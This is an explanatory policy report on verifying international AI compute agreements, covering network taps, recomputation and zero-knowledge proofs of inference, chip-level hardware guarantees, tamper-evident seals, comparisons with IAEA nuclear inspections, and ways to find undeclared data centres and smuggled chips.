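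Suppose a customer sends a question at 14:03 and receives an answer. A month later, the verifier selects that minute at random to check. The operator gives a sealed checking computer the stored traffic, the model and the batch size. The computer checks that the traffic matches the hashes recorded at the time, runs the model on the question and compares the answers. If the operator had sent out training updates disguised as answers, the model would not reproduce them. Both sides have to trust the checking computer, which is difficult when they are rival states.

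*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* covers the recording step for services that answer outside customers, and leaves replaying the run and determining whether it was legal to other systems. When a service sends its answer one token at a time, each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging. A data centre producing a million tokens a second would generate roughly 17 terabytes of outgoing traffic a day, which an operator could easily store.

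Training traffic is much heavier. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a pod's links would carry 131 GB a second, or 11 petabytes a day. A tap on those links would therefore have to record only a random sample. The verifier could instead tap only the outer boundary of the whole training cluster, but would then miss all the traffic between pods.

Incoming traffic is a weak point even for inference, because a computer can check an answer by recomputing it but can't recompute a customer's question. People may type anything, so an accomplice could hide data in a series of odd-looking prompts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests that a device on the network link could in principle reword prompts while keeping their meaning, which would destroy many hidden messages. Lawful customers might well object to having their prompts reworded.

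Engineers are now testing some of these parts together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with the DiFR test on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. The attacks will be the more useful test, because success with a cooperative operator is little evidence that the checks would catch one who wants to cheat.

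### Proving a reply without revealing the model

Recomputation requires a trusted machine to handle the operator's model and its customers' text. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it shows that a computation followed the stated steps but reveals none of the secret inputs, so the verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

A year ago such proofs were far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a possible tool for checking limits on the pace of AI development.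 Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, adds that regulators could use it to confirm that a company serves only approved models.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers some 16 million requests. For each request it proves, the provider builds a long mathematical record of the calculation. In an interactive proof, a verifier would ask random questions about this record that the provider could answer consistently only if the calculation were correct. FlashProve generates the questions with hash functions instead, so the proof is a file that anyone can check later.

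For a request of 1,024 tokens, the current maximum, the proof file is 18.78 MB. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Producing the proof took about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times when the ordinary system ran at its heaviest tested load.

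The extra cost is the share of requests proved multiplied by that overhead:

| Requests proved | Extra GPU time at 72 times | Extra GPU time at 94 times | Extra GPUs for a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,200% | 9,400% | 720,000 to 940,000 |
| 1% | 72% | 94% | 7,200 to 9,400 |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 720 to 940 |

Proving every request is infeasible, and proving 1% would nearly double an operator's hardware. Proving 0.1% is expensive but conceivable. The sampling formula suggests that a large service could prove a much smaller share, because detection depends on the number of proofs, not their share of the traffic. Proving 3,000 randomly chosen requests a day gives a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its replies. By Razzaq's figures, FlashProve proves 24 full-length requests in under four minutes, so a single H100 could prove all 3,000 in about eight hours.

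This makes proof seem much more practical than the overhead alone suggests. But a service with a billion requests a day could still falsify several hundred thousand of them before it was more likely than not to be caught. Many requests are also much longer than 1,024 tokens, especially when a model works through a programming task, and FlashProve cannot yet prove those.

People still have to check the proof system itself. The team used Lean, a program for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. It also wrote two verifiers, a slow one in Lean for reference and a fast one in C++ for daily use, which agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to read the Lean statements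 and compare them. Experts also have to audit the program that produces the proofs by hand, because it has no formal checks.

Even a perfect proof covers only the reply it was made for. The provider can produce it afterwards on other chips, and it does not show what else the data centre was doing. Enforcing a training ban with such proofs would still require taps or some other account of all the chips' work.

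### Why training is harder to prove

Proofs of training are much further behind. Published systems have handled light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on to an existing model, but not training a frontier model from scratch.

Inference is easier to check than training because the model stays the same and each request is small. A prompt of a million tokens, at 17 bits each, is about 2 MB, and anyone with the committed model can recompute the reply from it. A training step on Llama 3.1 405B starts from 5.7 terabytes of stored numbers and changes nearly all of them. FlashProve spreads its 39-minute commitment over millions of requests to one fixed model. A training proof built the same way would need a new commitment for every step it covered, while a step on the Llama model takes about six seconds. The operator could spread this work over many chips or prove only a sample of steps, but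 nobody has published an estimate of the resources this would take at frontier scale.

For now, recomputation is a more practical way to check a declared training run than cryptographic proof. With either method, a verifier may establish that a run used exactly the data and code in its transcript, but someone must still decide whether the rules allowed that data.

### Pausing training or learning to verify it

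This gap has led to a dispute over what to build first. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the two options. Inference-only verification aims to show that monitored chips only run permitted models, which would support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a FLOP cap. It is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

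AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes governments delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lui reports that its verification plan would start with inference only and add verified training later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the technology would take one or two years to prepare, and human auditors would make sure that operators had installed it and nobody had tampered with it. The plan projects that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in monitored sites, so other methods would have to find the rest.

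The main argument for starting with inference is that it would give governments time to develop better measures. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes crude measures that could make training impractical while inference continues. One is to recompute so much of the output that less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity remains for hidden data. Another is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that the operator loses a newly trained model before copying it elsewhere. The paper estimates that developers would need at least a year to find a way around any one of these measures, unless AI sped up the research. If installing them also took a year, governments would have two years in total to develop something better.

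In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause treaty signed today, without such tools, would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. On that view, inference-only checks would let the data centres reopen, which is a considerable benefit even if the checks are never good enough for training.

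Lui accepts that inference-only verification is useful and does not want everyone to switch to verifying training, but objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into one approach. There are good reasons for this caution. A tool that can only confirm the absence of training cannot check declarations under the EU's and California's laws. And if nobody has learned to verify training by the time a pause is due to end, governments will have to choose between extending the pause and letting training resume unchecked.

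Reinforcement learning also makes inference and training harder to tell apart. Recomputation would confirm that each of a model's attempts at a task was genuine inference, but the operator could then use undeclared chips to train a model on those attempts.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a different first step, although Lifland also co-wrote Plan A. Companies would publish regular, audited reports on their compute use, much as Dean and Larsen suggest. Lifland argues that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. The reports could begin with ordinary audits before the taps and proofs are ready, but auditors who must distinguish one kind of research from another need to understand training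 as well as inference.

Hashes, random sampling and taps are useful for verifying both inference and training, so starting with inference doesn't waste the effort. Training verification also needs reproducible training software and a great deal of storage for intermediate models, which an inference-only programme would have little reason to pay for. Amodo writes that some of its tools work for several rules and others for only one, and that engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

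## Why the measuring equipment itself needs inspection

Network taps, power sensors and chips that sign records would all gather evidence automatically, but most of this equipment would sit in buildings that the operator controls. An operator who could alter it unnoticed could pass every check. The argument for keeping inspectors has four steps:

1. An automatic check is worth no more than the device that makes it.
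2. The operator holds the device.
3. A device cannot by itself prove that its makers built it honestly, that someone installed it correctly and that nobody has tampered with it since.
4. Somebody therefore has to examine the equipment in person.

Engineers have partial solutions for the first three steps, and how much inspection is still needed depends on how well those solutions work. Several rely on hardware that is still being designed.

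### The proposed hardware

The most direct approach is to build the measuring equipment into the AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop, describes four uses for such mechanisms: reporting on training and inference, showing which chips are working together, verifying location, and letting a chip run only with a valid licence. Some of this might need only new firmware, because recent chips already hold secret keys and check signatures when they start.

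Nvidia's H100 has counters that track FLOP. Ansari considers reusing them the cheapest way to meter compute but the weakest against a dishonest operator, because they are debugging tools that an operator can access through the firmware. Another proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have enough room for defences against physical attack.

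*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a sealed enclosure holds an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" that performs the checks. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count operations and combine its count with those from other enclosures. It could then sign a statement that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. Software updates could add new kinds of check.

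Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the guarantee processor could also repeat some of the AI chip's work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so checking one of them would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

A different approach adds devices to data centres that already exist. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, combine such devices with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

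1. Inspectors check the hardware in the operator's data centre, and sensors then watch it for changes.
2. Network devices send the verifier hashes of the data passing between groups of chips.
3. The operator later sends the data, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes and run the verifier's tests. Only the results leave the building.

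The neutral site would give rival states a checking computer that both could trust. Chips with confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner, could produce the hashes in place of the network devices or alongside them.

| Equipment | What exists now | Estimated time to wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on current chips | Commercial products with limited protection against physical attack | Already available on some chips |
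| New mechanisms inside the chip | Designs, but no working tamper-resistant meter | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years of deployment |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power, but no complete system | 3.7 to 7.9 years if integrated into new chips |
| Retrofitted network devices | Designs and early pilots | Several months at the earliest |
| Neutral data centre | A proposal | A few years of serious effort |

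Ansari takes the estimate for new on-chip mechanisms from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. The two stages would take five and a half to eight years in total, so a project that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can insist on new chip features only while a few countries dominate advanced chipmaking. Ansari estimates that this period will end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, which leaves little time to spare.

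Petrie and Aarne reach a similar upper limit by a different method. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. They wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had yet made the full design or tested it against physical attack.

The estimate of several months for retrofitted devices is optimistic. Harack and colleagues themselves say that the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network devices at scale are still largely unknown. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a schematic design for one such device, the "Secure Gateway Device". The neutral data centre would also have to withstand hacking by states, and Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre that can. Avellar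 and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test verification methods before an international agreement depends on them.

### Evidence that does not depend on one device

Not every check depends on trusting the device that performs it. A cryptographic proof such as FlashProve's is equally convincing no matter who built the machine that produced it. But each proof covers only one computation, so a verifier enforcing a cap or a pause would still need equipment that records everything the chips do.

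Several devices together can also be more reliable than any one of them. Harack and colleagues propose recording network traffic, power use, heat and sound separately, with a different secret key for each record. An operator would then have to falsify all the records consistently. This works best when the devices have different makers and different weaknesses. It doesn't help if the operator runs a forbidden job on chips that none of the devices monitors.

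The operator's possession of the equipment matters less when a regulator is checking a cloud company's customers, because the company runs the machines and usually has little reason to help a customer cheat. Petrie and Aarne think fairly weak protection may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the equipment. Two rival states, however, have no intermediary that both trust. The neutral data centre would remove the checking computers from the operator's control, but the taps and sensors would have to stay beside the operator's chips.

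### Was the device built honestly?

Attestation is the main way to check a device remotely. When the device starts, it checks the maker's signature on its firmware. The verifier then compares the device's signed record of its software with a list of approved programs. This comparison can reveal a changed program within seconds. Without attestation, inspectors would have to examine the software on every machine.

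Attestation depends on the key still being secret and the start-up check working. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone briefly disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, which can make the chip accept unsigned firmware. Design flaws can also undermine attestation. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a system for protecting software from the owner of the machine, and Ansari treats its history as a warning. A design flaw can affect every device of the same type and leave no physical trace, so inspectors might miss it too, and fixing it requires a security update.

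Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, can rule out many of these flaws. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on some small processors inside its GPUs. But the proof applies to the design, and the manufactured chip may differ from it. The proof also may not cover what happens when someone disturbs the chip's voltage.

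Publishing the design lets both sides search it for hidden functions, but someone still has to check that the finished chip matches the design. That is feasible for a simple chip made with older technology, because a microscope can image its circuits. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. The only known way to map them is to image a layer, strip it off and continue with the next, which destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues add that no known method can show that a second chip is identical to the one examined.

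The need to inspect measuring equipment is a strong argument for small devices separate from the AI chip. A network tap or sensor doesn't need the newest manufacturing technology, so engineers from both sides could design it together, watch the factory make it and examine the result. They would not have to trust the AI chip. Mechanisms inside the chip are harder to bypass, but also harder for a suspicious foreign government to check.

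Random sampling extends the laboratory's findings to devices that nobody takes apart. Suppose an operator has 10,000 measuring devices, and the verifier removes 60 at random and destroys them in the laboratory. If 5% of the devices contain a hidden alteration that the laboratory can recognise, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If only 1% are altered, the chance of catching one falls to 45%. If a violator needs to alter only one device, it falls to 0.6%. Sampling therefore works well against violations that require altering many devices, such as hiding a large training run from separate meters, but poorly where a single device guards the only exit from a data centre or gives access to a whole group of chips. The verifier also has to choose the samples and take them away itself, because an operator allowed to choose would send unaltered ones.

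Buying devices from several makers partly addresses this problem. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving three guarantee processors from different manufacturers the same instructions and comparing their outputs. If one output differs, the result from the other two is used, so a dishonest maker would need an accomplice. Harack and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for network records, with one device from the operator, one from the verifier and one from a third party. A faulty or malicious device could still disrupt the process by constantly producing results that conflict with the others.

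Ansari judges that even a state could not plausibly open and edit thousands of chips one by one. A state would probably insert a hidden function during design, manufacture or packaging instead, so that every chip in a production run contained it. To counter this, Petrie and colleagues want experts from the other side to review each design decision, destroy samples to see whether they match the documents, and oversee the factories that make the key components.

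### Was it installed correctly and left alone?

A tap that works correctly will still record the wrong traffic if it is attached to the wrong cable. Attestation can establish what software the tap is running, but not where its cable leads or whether another cable bypasses it. Comparing the records with power use may expose a large discrepancy, but somebody has to trace the cables and search for radio transmitters to establish that no other connection exists. Harack and colleagues warn that this search becomes harder as transmitters shrink.

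After installation, seals and enclosures can reduce the need for inspectors to return. The simplest are tamper-evident, so anyone who opens them leaves a mark. Harack and colleagues mention a low-tech method of identifying chips with adhesive glitter. An inspector photographs the glitter's random pattern and compares it with the photograph at the next visit. A person still has to check the seals and glitter, but cameras, infrared sensors and sound detectors can monitor the room between visits.

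An enclosure can also let a verifier detect tampering remotely. Petrie and Aarne describe walls containing a fine conductive mesh with unique electrical properties, which the device measures to derive its secret key. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement, so the device can no longer produce valid signatures and the verifier can tell that the enclosure was damaged. Reading the mesh may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors. Someone must also have recorded which key belongs to the intact enclosure when it was sealed.

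More active enclosures detect an intrusion and erase the key immediately. Four devices on the market, made by IBM and Private Machines, have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment. Petrie and Aarne know of no publicly reported break of any of them, though attackers did break an older IBM device. These products protect small security processors, whereas an AI chip is difficult to seal because it gives off far more heat.

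The right standard for tamper resistance depends on who might attack the equipment. Ansari argues that tampering should cost commercial operators and criminal groups more than complying would, and that tampering by states should leave detectable evidence. This is more realistic than demanding an enclosure nobody can open, but it requires inspectors to keep looking for that evidence.

Frequent signed messages can shorten the time available for tampering. If a device has to answer a new challenge every few seconds, the operator cannot take it away for a week unnoticed. But AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues caution that a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering. Software can check power and network records for an explanation, and if they don't provide one, someone has to inspect the device in person.

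### How much inspection remains

These methods remove the need for most routine inspection of chips and software, but inspectors still have to establish that the equipment is sound. Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections of millions of chips infeasible. They expect intensive inspection when a data centre joins the scheme, then return visits when the operator changes the hardware, when the verifier challenges something, and occasionally at random.

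If the operator of a site with 10,000 chips groups them into sealed enclosures of up to 128, inspectors can check 79 seals instead of 10,000 chips. But if 5% of the chips need replacing each year, the operator has to make 500 repairs, each of which means opening a seal. If an inspector had to attend every repair, the seals would create more visits than they avoided.

The operator could instead save up its repairs for one supervised visit every three months. About 60 broken chips, or 0.6% of the site's capacity, would be waiting for repair at any moment, provided the rest of each enclosure could keep working. Four visits a year would be enough for ordinary maintenance, with extra visits for alarms and random checks. Larger enclosures need fewer seals, but each contains more parts that can break.

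With automation, fewer inspectors would go through an operator's logs or count chips every month, and more would review designs, watch production, test samples and supervise installation. Commercial attestation and occasional audits might be enough for a domestic regulator dealing with established cloud companies. A treaty between rivals would need inspectors at the factory, in the laboratory and at the data centre, because attestation is reliable only if the hardware producing it is.

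### How nuclear inspectors use instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used both inspectors and instruments to check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. An inspector has to remove a traditional metal seal and send it to a laboratory to be examined. Electronic seals record each time they are opened and can send that record to the agency. Surveillance cameras and unattended radiation detectors can also transmit their data, if the state has agreed.

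The IAEA is still extending this remote monitoring. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records that between July 2024 and June 2025 the agency approved routine remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates and a dual containment and surveillance system at a storage facility in Brazil. A dual system covers the same material with two independent devices, so coverage continues if one fails.

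People still do much of the work around the instruments. According to a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, inspectors install the cameras and seals, take samples, confirm how much material is present, and examine the facility's design and records. They return regularly to collect recordings and check the seals. A remote signal can alert the agency if a camera fails or a seal opens unexpectedly, but inspectors may have to remeasure the material to find out whether any is missing.

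The number of these checks has changed little in recent years. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, the agency carried out 3,011 verifications in the field in 2018, up from 2,843 the year before. In 183 cases it used a right of access that gives the state at most 24 hours' notice, and sometimes only two hours'. For 2024, the IAEA reports more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

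Nuclear Engineering International reports similar totals for 2023, when inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at these locations. That averages roughly 11 days per location, though the agency spends more time where the material is most sensitive.

Remote monitoring may have saved labour even though the total stayed steady. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept growing, so instruments may have let the same number of inspectors cover more of it. The IAEA also recently revised its planning for 45 states, with modest effects. For almost all of them, the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell. The precedent supports using instruments to limit the growth of inspection, but gives little reason to expect them to replace it.

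Both the instruments and the visits depend on the host state's cooperation. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran continued to admit inspectors to facilities that the attacks of June 2025 had not affected, but withheld other reports and access that its safeguards agreement required. A better seal would not have secured those reports or that access.

### Where the comparison with data centres ends

Data centres are in some ways easier to inspect than missile sites. An inspector mostly sees the building's layout, equipment and cables, which are what they came to check. Harack and colleagues therefore expect these visits to reveal fewer secrets than the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1987. They advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that this remains true.

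AI chips are also harder to verify than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that a detector can measure independently of what the state reports. An AI chip has no comparable signature at a border, and a meter built into it relies on the same hardware the verifier is trying to check. A container of spent fuel can also stay closed for years, while data centre operators constantly have to repair and replace chips.

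The most serious difference between monitoring uranium and monitoring chips appears when the equipment fails. If a camera in a uranium store stops working for a week, inspectors can measure the uranium afterwards to find out whether any is missing. But if a network tap in a data centre fails for a week, the operator could train a model, copy it to another site and erase the original. Inspectors would find the chips still there and could establish that the tap had failed, but they might never learn what the chips had been used for. A data centre therefore needs overlapping devices even more than a nuclear store does.

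## Finding chips and data centres that nobody has declared

Every check described so far starts with a chip the verifier already knows about. A power sensor or a cryptographic proof can confirm that a declared cluster follows the rules, but it can't reveal an undeclared cluster in another province. Better monitoring of declared chips makes the search for undeclared ones more important, because an operator who can't cheat on declared chips has more reason to acquire others in secret.

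### Searching for buildings

A large data centre needs a substation, backup generators and rows of cooling units, and it gives off heat day and night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes training software to recognise such sites in satellite images. Commercial satellites can resolve details smaller than a metre, and infrared images may reveal heat from a site whose equipment is hidden. Analysts would remove declared sites from the software's list of possible sites and investigate the rest, much as the IAEA uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan inspections.

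A satellite image doesn't show which processors are inside a building, and ordinary web servers and cryptocurrency miners need power and cooling too. An operator can also make a data centre harder to detect by building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

Hidden sites are rare, so even accurate detection software would produce mostly false leads. Suppose it scans 50,000 large industrial buildings, ten of which conceal AI chips. If it recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, analysts receive nine real leads and about 500 false ones. These rates are illustrative, because Wasil and colleagues propose the method without measuring its accuracy.

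Electricity data can narrow the list of possible sites. A program could search utility records for large, steady loads that no declared business explains, and a government without access to those records might obtain them by espionage. Wasil and colleagues note that an operator could respond by putting the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption is harder to see. Someone still has to visit the site of an unexplained load to find out what is using the power.

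Checking whether a buyer has enough electricity to run the chips can also expose a suspicious order before they leave the factory. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that these servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A program that compared orders with buyers' power supplies could have flagged this one, and an export officer could then have asked where the servers were going.

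The same case gives a rough idea of how small a site must be to blend in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 80,000 chips in the alleged scheme, which works out at roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The time in the last column assumes H100s running at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 days |
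| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 9.5 months |

A load of 130 megawatts is hard to conceal, but many factories use 1.3 megawatts. There is no fixed size at which detection fails, because a site that stands out in farmland may go unnoticed on an industrial estate. A 1.3-megawatt site could exceed a 10^25 limit within a year but would need almost eight years to reach 10^26. Searching for buildings is therefore much better suited to enforcing high limits than low ones. However, an operator could spread a larger run over several small sites, using the low-communication training methods described earlier.

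### Searching trade records

Many chips cross several borders on the way to a hidden site, and mismatched customs records can be a sign of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Software can calculate gaps like this whenever new customs figures appear.

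Many gaps between countries' trade records have innocent explanations. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. This is partly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

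Nanos and colleagues still think many of the servers contain AI chips, because those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. They estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip supply chain, and they go too far in calling the public figures "infallible". The customs category also includes ordinary servers, and although the high average price is a good reason to investigate, it cannot show what any one shipment contains.

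A sudden rise in trade is also ambiguous. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia could have been passing the machines on to China or building its own data centres, and may well have been doing both.

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead of national totals (C4ADS, 2026). It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records covering July 2025 to January 2026, it also found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts.

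These findings are more specific than a gap in national statistics, but the 50 shipments are worth less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its totals almost certainly understate the problem.

Smugglers can avoid such searches by lying on the customs form. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, in which the servers were declared as electric components. Software could compare a package's declared contents with its weight, value and sender, but an officer has to open the box to confirm what is inside.

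### Following each chip from factory to rack

An inventory is more precise than trade statistics because every chip or server has a serial number. The manufacturer lists what it ships, each buyer reports what it resells, and a program compares the list with the machines in the racks. Any serial number missing from the racks is a lead to investigate.

No government has a complete list of this kind. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that companies notify the US Bureau of Industry and Security whenever controlled chips are exported, re-exported or change owners. The American rule of November 2026 should create some of the missing records. It limits remote access and requires licences to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to the Council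 on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

The best-known attempt to check a company's chip inventory against its imports involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the American government's request and found about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 missing.

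Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. It told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling and has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry and customs service are checking whether the company's local unit re-exported any chips.

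The subtraction took seconds, but a year later the parties still disagree about what the result means. An independent inspector could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many serial numbers matched at each site. Until someone does, the 50,000-chip discrepancy is serious but does not prove smuggling.

Inspectors can also be deceived. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. A dummy server may look real but can't produce a chip's signed reply, so inspectors should combine a physical count with the electronic checks described earlier.

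Serial numbers also helped trace a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips to Shanghai. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that a Chinese company had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, and the server maker Gigabyte matched them to a machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) adds that Gigabyte doesn't know how the machine reached China. Gigabyte had required customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers, but it couldn't learn from those promises where the servers went.

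A tracker hidden in a shipment could have alerted agents sooner. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). A tracker reports its position without anyone watching the port. But it stays with the crate, so a smuggler who unpacks the servers can leave it behind, and a metal container may block its signal. Agents also have to choose which shipments to track, and then intercept the goods in time.

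Researchers have also looked for signs of restricted hardware in finished models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in models from China. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because the developers could have rented the chips in another country.

### Informants and interviews

A secret data centre needs electricians, drivers and engineers, and any of them might reveal it. People who live nearby may also notice the construction. Baker and colleagues think it is hard to predict how well such sources would work. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on how well those people can lie.

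Money may persuade insiders to report export violations. CNAS proposes a reward programme like the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. It estimates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so an informant might receive $20 million to $60 million. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025.

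Rewards are less useful when the violator is a government that can watch or imprison its staff. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees, in case the state blocks their other ways of contacting a verifier. If inspectors interview everyone, each employee who talks to them also attracts less suspicion. Software can compare the answers with travel records, purchase orders and other interviews, but an interviewer has to decide which inconsistencies to pursue and whether a frightened witness is lying. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

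Informants have made some of the largest claims about smuggling. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that relied on two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. They said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. No audit has confirmed that number, and it is unclear how many of the chips came from Megaspeed. Investigators would need invoices, bank transfers or serial numbers before they could rely on the figure.

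Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was happening, but he did not say how many chips were involved. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Huang's answers were evasive.

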